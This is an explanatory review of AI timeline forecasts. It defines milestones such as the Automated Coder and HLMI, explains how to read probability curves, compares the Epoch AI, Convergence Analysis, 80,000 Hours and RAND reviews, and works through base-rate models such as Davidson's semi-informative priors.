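# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive: models, judgements and how to combine them

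## What AI timeline forecasts predict and how to read them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and a few small research groups publish these forecasts, and governments and companies use them to estimate how long they have to prepare. The forecast dates vary widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, which researchers answered in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that machines would be able to take over every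 occupation by 2098.

Part of this spread comes from disagreement about AI. Much of the rest arises because forecasters use similar names for different events or report different points on a probability curve.

### The milestones

The narrowest milestones concern work inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Halstead, tracks the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), which is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives this definition and a test for it. If an AC were available today and ran on 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without any AI.

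Research requires both coding and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough at both that a company would prefer to rely on it entirely rather than on a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies.

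None of this requires a robot, but AI Impacts asks about something wider. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, but taken literally they include physical work such as wiring a house. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, so it is puzzling that their dates in the latest survey are 56 years apart.

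From least to most demanding, the order is roughly this:

| Milestone | Work it covers | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding at a leading AI company | The company's software engineers |
| SAR | AI research, coding included | The best human AI researchers |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best human professionals |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers, at lower cost |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers, at lower cost |

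The order is only rough because the definitions use different human standards. TED-AI has to match the best professionals, while HLMI has to beat human workers in general, but at everything and more cheaply.

The term HLMI needs particular care because its definition varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for a machine that could do the majority of jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. This is much less demanding than the definition AI Impacts has used since its first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A system could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and still be very bad at surgery. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid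 to do them. Even specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, attach Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to the dates that AI Impacts collected for its stricter one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work, but it has no agreed threshold, so each forecaster sets their own. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, much as OpenAI's charter does. According to a 2023 review of timelines by the research group Epoch AI, the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which the judges try to expose the machine) against a top-5% human with experts on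 call. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with its own narrower milestones.

Transformative AI (TAI), unlike the other targets, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often use a measurable version of this, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. TAI has no fixed place in the order above, because a system short of TED-AI might transform the economy, while a TED-AI used only inside one company might have little effect for a while.

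### Capability, deployment, transformation

That last possibility reflects a distinction that Sarma and colleagues draw between three events. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

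Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. A laboratory could have the system running in 2030, but firms might then need until the late 2030s to reorganise around it, slowed by regulators, unions and old software. Employment statistics might not show a dramatic change for several years after that.

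The length of the gap is also uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough AI could help deploy itself. Forecasters therefore can't convert a capability date into a transformation date by adding a standard number of years.

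The split does not simply follow professional lines, either. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 but only a modest change in the economy over the same years, with annual US growth of 2.5% against a typical official or private medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

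HLMI and FAOL are capability milestones, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They suspect that some respondents thought of adoption anyway when asked about occupations. Other forecasters date different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several things people mean by "timelines", which include when humans drop out of AI research, when human decisions no longer matter, and when humans go extinct.

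### Reading a probability curve

Behind a single date there is usually a whole curve. For each time *t*, a cumulative probability curve *F*(*t*) gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. If *T* stands for the unknown arrival date, *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*). Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 2045 | 2080 |
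|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 4% | 10% | 22% | 31% | 38% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, here the end of 2034. The 10% point is the end of 2028 and the 90% point is the end of 2080, so this forecaster sees an 80% chance of arrival between those two dates. One can read the curve from year to probability or from probability to year. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability by given years, and the other half for the years by which it would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

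The mode is the single most likely year of arrival. Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the probability for each year: 6% for 2028, 12% for 2029, 9% for 2030, 7% for 2031, and about 4% a year from then to 2034. The mode is therefore 2029, five years before the median, though the forecaster still thinks it 88% likely that the milestone will arrive in some other year.

A forecast's mode and median differ because its curve is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades. Real forecasts have this shape. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave three curves for the Automated Coder. Lifland's had its 10% point in June 2027, its median in January 2030 and its 90% point in October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead shared a 10% point of January 2027, but their 90% points were April 2030 and January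 2050, so comparing only their 10% points would have hidden a disagreement of almost twenty years. All three forecasters became more bullish in November.

Comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one can exaggerate how much the forecast has changed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario set around what the group then considered the most likely year for AGI. When it released new forecasts some months later, several newspapers reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a real delay but a shorter one than reported.

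Some forecasts have no median. Suppose a second forecaster thinks the invented curve is right if the milestone is achievable, but gives only a 45% chance that it is. Every probability on the curve is then multiplied by 0.45. The 10% point moves only from the end of 2028 to roughly the start of 2030, but the curve levels off at 45% and never reaches the 50% needed for a median. Statistical fitting can hide such a view. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of lopsided curves, to each respondent's three answers. Every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, so the fit can represent a belief that the milestone may never come only as a very late date.

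Forecasts also come with conditions attached. Lifland and colleagues gave their November dates on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as a pause that companies agree on or governments impose. The HLMI question carries a milder condition, that science continues without major disruption. To get from a conditional forecast to a forecast of what will actually happen, one has to add the other branch:

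P(by *t*) = P(by *t* | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by *t* | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall probability is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 47.5%. Allowing for a slowdown changes the forecast from "probably by the end of 2027" to "probably later", even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology is the same. The no-slowdown condition is easy to overlook when comparing old and new dates, and the AI Futures Project settled on it only in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group had not been clear about it before then. Some members had assumed no slowdown, while the group's published notes implied an allowance for one.

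### Models and judgements

Forecasters produce these curves in two ways. A model-based forecast is the output of an explicit model, with assumptions and parameters that anyone can inspect and change. A judgement-based forecast is the overall probability that a person or group settles on after weighing whatever seems relevant, including models. Epoch AI divided the forecasts in its review into these two types. Its staff rated models by how likely their assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and forecasters by how likely they were to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

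The same person can have a model that gives one forecast and a personal forecast that differs from it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's parameters, had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model left out. The model also relies on judgement, since the group describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses. A third date is also in circulation, the one the model produces when every parameter is set to its median. It can differ noticeably from the median of the simulations in which the parameters vary.

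Models can take an inside view or an outside view. An inside-view model is based on the causes of AI progress, such as how fast computing power grows and algorithms improve. An outside-view model ignores most of these causes and is based on comparable cases, such as how long research fields take to reach their big goals or how often economies have shifted to a much faster mode of growth. Judgements can also take either view. Epoch AI thought that most of the people whose judgements it collected were probably reasoning from the inside view.

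Epoch AI also suggested that model-based forecasts are roughly "prior-forming" and judgement-based ones "posterior-forming". In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an outside-view model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, or odds of 1 to 9. If recent progress in AI is six times as likely in a world where TAI comes by 2036 as in one where it does not, the odds become 6 to 9, and the posterior is 40%.

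On this view, a person starts with the model's forecast and reaches a judgement by updating it on everything else they know. This fits outside-view models well. It fits inside-view models less well because they already include much of the evidence about computing power and algorithms that the person would otherwise update on, so updating on it again would count it twice.

The same risk arises when someone averages a model with a judgement that relies on it. Epoch AI's list of models includes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which uses the human brain and evolution to estimate the computing power needed for TAI. Its list of judgements includes Cotra's personal forecast from 2022, which she derived from the same model with revised inputs.

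## What the published reviews collected and concluded

Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a collection of timeline forecasts, because forecasters read each other's work. At least four groups have published such collections since 2023. They differ over which forecasts to include and what to do with them, and only Epoch AI pooled them mathematically.

### Epoch AI's ten forecasts

Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla wrote Epoch AI's review, which came out in January 2023. They took forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and were easy to put into probabilities. Among judgements they preferred the pooled views of groups, and they took an individual's view only if it was both explicit and influential. That left five models and five judgements:

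| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
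| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgement | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | Judgement | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Judgement | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Judgement | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

Whole brain emulation means simulating a human brain in detail on a computer, so that row gives dates for a different route to powerful AI. The outside-view models are based on how long AI research has gone without reaching its goal (semi-informative priors), past jumps to faster economic growth (phase transitions) and the pace of major discoveries in the field (insights). Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. The milestones also differ, from TAI to Samotsvety's adversarial Turing test, so Epoch AI warned readers to be especially careful with the pooled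 figures.

Epoch AI's main finding was that inside-view models give earlier dates than outside-view models, and that people's judgements are often earlier still. The medians support this, but the two kinds of model barely differ for 2030. The inside-view models give probabilities of 1% and 8%, and the outside-view models give 3% to 6%. They differ more for later dates because the outside-view models put much of their probability centuries from now. Epoch AI interprets that probability as representing futures in which TAI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen.

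The gap between models and people, by contrast, already appears in the forecasts for 2030. The lowest judgement-based forecast, 12% from the AI Impacts survey, is higher than the highest model forecast. Epoch AI could not tell whether people distrusted the models or accepted their reasoning but would have used different inputs.

Epoch AI estimated some of the figures in the table. Where a forecaster had given no probability for one of the chosen years, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to figures the forecaster had given and read the missing value off the curve. It expected the fitted values to misrepresent some of the forecasters' beliefs, and Karnofsky's row is a likely example. In 2021 Karnofsky had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and ignored the one for 2036. The resulting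 curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. This is consistent with "more than 10%" by 2036, but someone who believed it would be unlikely to describe the chance that way. Cotra's personal forecast stopped at 60% by 2050, so the 97% for 2100 also comes from the curve.

The inclusion rule also excluded some well-known work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, had not explained his forecast in enough detail. David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential model of long-run economic growth, contained no explicit forecast of AI. A rule that favours neat probabilities tends to leave out people who think AGI is far off, because they rarely give numbers.

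Epoch AI pooled the models and the judgements separately and never combined the two. The median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. When Epoch posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader noted the 44-year gap and asked how much weight each kind of forecast deserved. Another wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were of each other. The review does not resolve either issue, but it warns that the pooled result for the models depends heavily on the weights, and even more on the pooling method.

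### Reviews that include vaguer opinions

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that applies scenario planning to AI safety, published a broader review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, in March 2024. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote it from a list of sources that colleagues had helped compile, adding more as she wrote, without aiming to be comprehensive. The review covers surveys of experts and of the public, forecasting platforms and tournaments, thirteen individuals and two models. It divides the individuals into those who take short timelines seriously and those who object to them.

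When a reader asked how the individuals were picked, Qureshi described listing well-known people, looking for recent predictions from each, and then checking the list for gaps. The list leaned heavily towards early dates, so Qureshi looked for people who disagreed, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2019 thought human-level AI was more than a century away. The list also includes the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, although neither had offered a date. Epoch AI's rule would have excluded both. Including them gives a better picture of the range of opinion, but the balance between the camps reflects Qureshi's choices, so it shouldn't be used to judge how common each view is.

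Qureshi concluded that most recent medians fell within the next 10 to 40 years, or roughly 2034 to 2064. Some dates in the review's summary table fall outside that range. The table lists 2031 for Metaculus, 2033 for the Direct Approach, a newer Epoch AI model, and dates beyond 2100 for full automation of labour.

Qureshi also gave several reasons to distrust the agreement that remained. One is Platt's law, the observation that for decades people have put advanced AI about 30 years away. Over a third of the medians in the review fell 20 to 40 years after the forecaster gave them. Another is the information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so ten similar forecasts may contain little more evidence than one. The two models also both rely on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks will become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computing power, so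 it is less surprising that their medians are only about 20 years apart.

The review described superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, as generally doubtful about short timelines. Its evidence was a 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. A reader replied that Samotsvety's forecasters, many of them superforecasters, had given about 63%. The review omitted this forecast, which Qureshi had not known about.

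The table that this reader posted also lets us check Epoch AI's curve-fitting. Samotsvety's average date for a 90% chance of AGI was 2164, but in Epoch AI's refitted version it is 2104. The two medians are only two years apart, so the refitting distorted the end of the curve much more than the middle.

Despite these doubts, Qureshi thought short timelines were plausible enough to plan for. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a later report from Convergence Analysis, sets out seven scenarios of rapid progress and argues that TAI by 2035 is plausible.

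Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasters' judgements but no models. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, first published it in March 2025 and has since updated it. Todd grouped forecasters by expertise and compared the dates by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI. Leaders of AI companies gave 2026, Samotsvety about 2029, published AI researchers about 2032, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament 2047. Metaculus's date was 2027 in January 2025 and 2029 by February 2026.

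Each group in this comparison has strengths and weaknesses. Company leaders can see the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they need to raise money and have tended to be too optimistic. Published researchers understand the technology, but in 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Superforecasters have good records on political and economic questions a year or two ahead, but this may be little evidence of how well they can forecast a radically new technology decades ahead. Samotsvety's members know more about AI than most superforecasters, but they probably joined such a project because they already thought AI was important.

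Todd concluded that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030, and that this uncertainty is a reason to prepare. He argued that if 30% of experts thought an aeroplane would explode, the lack of a consensus would not make it sensible to board. The analogy supports taking precautions, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of AGI, which is what people dispute.

The figures in 80,000 Hours' review should be read with some care. The company leaders' date isn't tied to a clear definition. The table lists Samotsvety's forecast under the definition that Metaculus uses, but according to Epoch AI, the team was forecasting the adversarial Turing test. Todd says every group has shortened its estimates, but he gives only one forecast for the tournament superforecasters, so readers can't check whether theirs changed. The 2026 update revised the text but not the table, which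 still gives the Metaculus date as 2027.

### RAND's three positions

Sarma and colleagues had large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) write most of their review from the lead researcher's outlines, then checked and revised the text themselves. They say it is not a systematic review. They used their knowledge of the field to choose the main frameworks, most of which had appeared on blogs, forums and forecasting sites.

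They first sort forecasts by method: expert surveys, crowds and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. They treat the money that technology companies invest in AI as a further, indirect signal. Then they sort again, by what people believe about AI progress. This gives three positions, and one of them is broad enough to need two rows:

| Position | Central belief | Implied date |
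|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computing power and AI-assisted research are enough | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning also needs some targeted new ideas | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptics | Capable AI may come soon, but the economy will absorb it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

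Sarma and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as an example of a scaling maximalist. They cite LeCun as a paradigm shift advocate because he argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Economic skeptics answer a different question from the others, so the same person can be a scaling maximalist about AGI and an economic skeptic about its effects.

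Grouping people by their arguments, as the table does, is useful, but it is a poor guide to their dates. Working from LeCun's statements of 2023, Convergence Analysis recorded him as expecting human-level AI at some distant, unspecified time. In October 2024 he said that it would take several years if not a decade, with a long tail of later possibilities. Taken at face value, this is slightly earlier than the table's dates for paradigm shift advocates.

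Distinguishing the three positions helps show what evidence would change a forecast. Scaling maximalists and paradigm shift advocates disagree over whether larger versions of current systems will cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. A separate dispute is about how fast AI will speed up its own development. AI companies hold most of the data that would best settle it, such as records of how much research AI systems carry out. The dispute with the economic skeptics may be the hardest to settle early, because AI could have slow economic effects today and fast ones once it is much more capable.

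For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to understand the positions behind the forecasts instead of averaging the dates. Suppose half of all forecasters expect AGI in 2029 because they think scaling is enough, and the other half expect it in 2059 because they think it isn't. The average is 2044, which nobody expects. If much larger models then fail on unfamiliar problems, it makes sense to give up on the 2029 date rather than move the average back a year or two.

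This is a good argument against averaging dates. It is weaker against pooling probabilities, because a pooled curve for the same example would still show two separate rises, around 2029 and 2059. RAND's three positions also have no probabilities attached. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI by 2030 has to judge how likely the scaling maximalists are to be right, which is the same kind of judgement Epoch AI's staff made when they weighted the models. Someone who starts with RAND's positions will therefore probably need weights like Epoch AI's.

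Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of various signals, meaning how consistent and independent they are, not how well they predict a date. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, investment and the shift to earlier forecasts, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to specific dates.

The drafting method left some errors in the text. Human reviewers caught invented citations and muddled concepts in the drafts and rechecked every reference at the end, but the confusion over the definition of HLMI survived, as did the mistaken statement that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. Together these errors make the gap between the survey's two dates look sensible when it is puzzling. An appendix also puts the central estimates of the semi-informative priors model between the 2030s and the middle of the century, which is hard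 to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 20% by 2100. The three positions don't depend on these points, but it is safer to take individual numbers from the original sources.

### What the reviews agree on

All four reviews contain evidence that forecasts have moved earlier. Epoch AI noted that Samotsvety's timelines had shortened considerably between September 2022 and January 2023, as had Cotra's since 2020. Convergence Analysis recorded that the Metaculus median moved ten years earlier in the twelve months to February 2024. AI Impacts' median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after barely changing in the previous six years.

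The movement has not been steady. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the Metaculus dates moved two years later over the year to February 2026. The direction is even less clear over a longer period. Qureshi pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 in 2012–13, earlier than the median of 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But Müller and Bostrom's milestone was much easier to reach, so the comparison is weak evidence against a long-run trend.

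The reviews also agree that nobody has a proven method. AGI would be a one-off event, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. A good record on other questions may not carry over, and expertise in AI does not guarantee skill at forecasting. All four warn that the forecasts use different definitions. None of the reviews treats an early arrival as too unlikely to matter, and Qureshi, Todd, and Sarma and colleagues all recommend preparing for one while the date remains uncertain.

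This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be, because the reviews share sources. All of them use the AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus, and Sarma and colleagues cite both Epoch AI's review and Todd's. The same caution applies to the high rating that Sarma and colleagues give the shift to earlier dates, which they describe as consistent across independent methods. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw ChatGPT arrive in late 2022, and many of them read each other's forecasts. Their shared movement shows that opinion changed, but it is harder to say how far the evidence justified the change, although a shared reaction to real progress is at least better founded than a fashion.

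### Figures that newer work has replaced

All four reviews use survey results that are now out of date. Epoch AI used the 2022 survey's median for HLMI, 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. The other three used the 2023 survey's median, 2047. In the latest survey, the median is 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour, down from 2116.

The Metaculus median was 2039 in Epoch AI's review and 2031 in Convergence Analysis'; 80,000 Hours' updated text gives a more recent figure of 2033, for February 2026. Cotra's 2020 model produced 2052 with its original inputs, but progress has been faster than those inputs assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on computing trends bring the central estimates of such models to around 2030.

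Their own report is also out of date on one point. It cites Kokotajlo's move to about 2030 as an example of a prominent forecaster choosing a later date, but the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

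## Models based on historical base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases. The three outside-view models in Epoch AI's review rely on base rates and use almost no information about what AI systems can do. Their supporters consider this an advantage, but that choice has become harder to defend as AI has improved.

### From Laplace's rule to semi-informative priors

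Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built the most detailed of these models, described in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used and whether they had built AGI, but nothing else about how good their systems were. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by a given year. By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He focuses on 2036 because Karnofsky had published an estimate for that year.

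He starts from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. Suppose all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun rises with the same unknown probability each day, and that before any observations, every value of this probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

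For AGI, each year of failure is counted in the same way as a sunrise. There were 64 such years between 1956 and 2020, so the chance of failing again is 65/66 in the next year, 66/67 in the year after that, and so on. Multiplying these fractions for 16 years gives a 65/81 chance of continued failure, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule's initial forecast is far too high. Before any research has taken place, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never go that well. As a result, the forecast is still too high after 64 failures. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

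Davidson's solution is to keep Laplace's method but choose a more sensible starting point. Call the probability that the first trial succeeds *f*. Laplace's rule sets *f* at 1/2, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Setting *f* at 1/300 amounts to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*f* + *n*), so the chance that it fails is (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n*). To get the chance that *m* more trials all fail, one multiplies *m* of these fractions together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves a simple formula:

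P(success within *m* more trials) = 1 − (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *f* = 1/300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The formula also shows that a long record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixty-four years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who began with 1/300 would have expected such a run with 82% probability. Davidson concludes that the record so far can't by itself justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who gives a much lower figure is relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries, or on evidence that the model leaves out.

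### Choosing the inputs

The result depends most on *f*, which Davidson estimated from four kinds of comparable event. He thought the most relevant kind was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he settled on a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. Perhaps two developments have transformed work and society, which suggests that *f* is below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data, with roughly a 1/170 chance of being settled in any year, but they resemble AGI the least. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, an *f* above 1/100 would imply that such technologies arrive implausibly often.

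Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. His preferred range for *f* is 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

The start date matters less. Counting from 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 4.1%. Counting from about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%. Even counting from 5000 BC gives about 3%, if ancient years are given less weight because technology advanced so slowly then.

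Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He assumes that *f* = 1/300 per year would be right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials. In the formula, *n* rises from 64 to 160 and *m* from 16 to 40, while 1/*f* stays at 300, which doubles the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

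In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition to estimate how much compute research is worth. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the total years of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives a probability of 7% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. If one doubling of research were worth only one doubling of compute, the probabilities would be 13% and 22%.

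Davidson also tried setting the probability per trial using estimates of how much computation a human brain does by age 30 and how much evolution did. Including these estimates raised his central figure for compute to 15%. He acknowledged that they depart from the spirit of the exercise, since they concern how someone might build AGI.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
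|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the other 10% on AGI being impossible. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, he then shifted weight from versions that had made it likely by then to those that had made it unlikely. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 estimate falls to 1% with more cautious inputs and rises to 18% with more aggressive ones.

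### Counting discoveries

The insight-based model counts major technical insights in the history of AI instead of years. According to Epoch AI, the count includes discoveries at least as significant as the long short-term memory network, a 1990s design that helps neural networks retain information over long sequences. The model fits a straight line to the count since 1945, which assumes that insights will keep arriving at a steady rate.

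The hard part is estimating how many insights AGI needs. Users can enter their own guess or use a Pareto distribution, in which small totals are the most likely but enormous ones remain possible. If researchers have made *k* insights so far, the probability that AGI needs no more than *c* times *k* is 1 − *c*^(−α), where α controls how long the tail is. Doubling the present count has a 50% chance of being enough if α = 1, but only a 16% chance if α = 0.25. If the count began at zero in 1945 and has grown steadily, it will not double until about 2107, so the model's median can fall after the year 3000 when α is small.

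This model is closer to Davidson's than it looks. Davidson notes that Laplace's rule becomes a Pareto distribution with α = 1 when the trials are made very small. In both models, the main evidence is how much effort has already been made without success.

The straight line is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if more funding or help from AI speeds up discovery. The model also excludes computing power, on the view that AGI will require new ideas. This fits the position of those RAND calls paradigm shift advocates, but a scaling maximalist would object that insights are the wrong thing to count.

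### Counting economic doublings

The phase-transition model covers a much longer period. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's description of world output as three eras of exponential growth, based on foraging, farming and industry. Output grew far faster in each era than in the one before, but it doubled a similar number of times in the first two, about 8.9 in the foraging era and 7.5 in the farming era. It has doubled about ten times so far in the industrial era, so a transition to a new era soon would not be surprising. Two completed eras are very little evidence, though, and estimates for the foraging era are especially uncertain.

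The model assumes that the number of doublings in an era follows an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. The three eras contain 26.4 doublings in total, and the probability that the present era lasts for at least *x* more doublings is (26.4/(26.4 + *x*))². World output now doubles about every 20 years, so the chance of a transition within two doublings, or 40 years, is 14%. The median wait is about 11 doublings, or more than two centuries.

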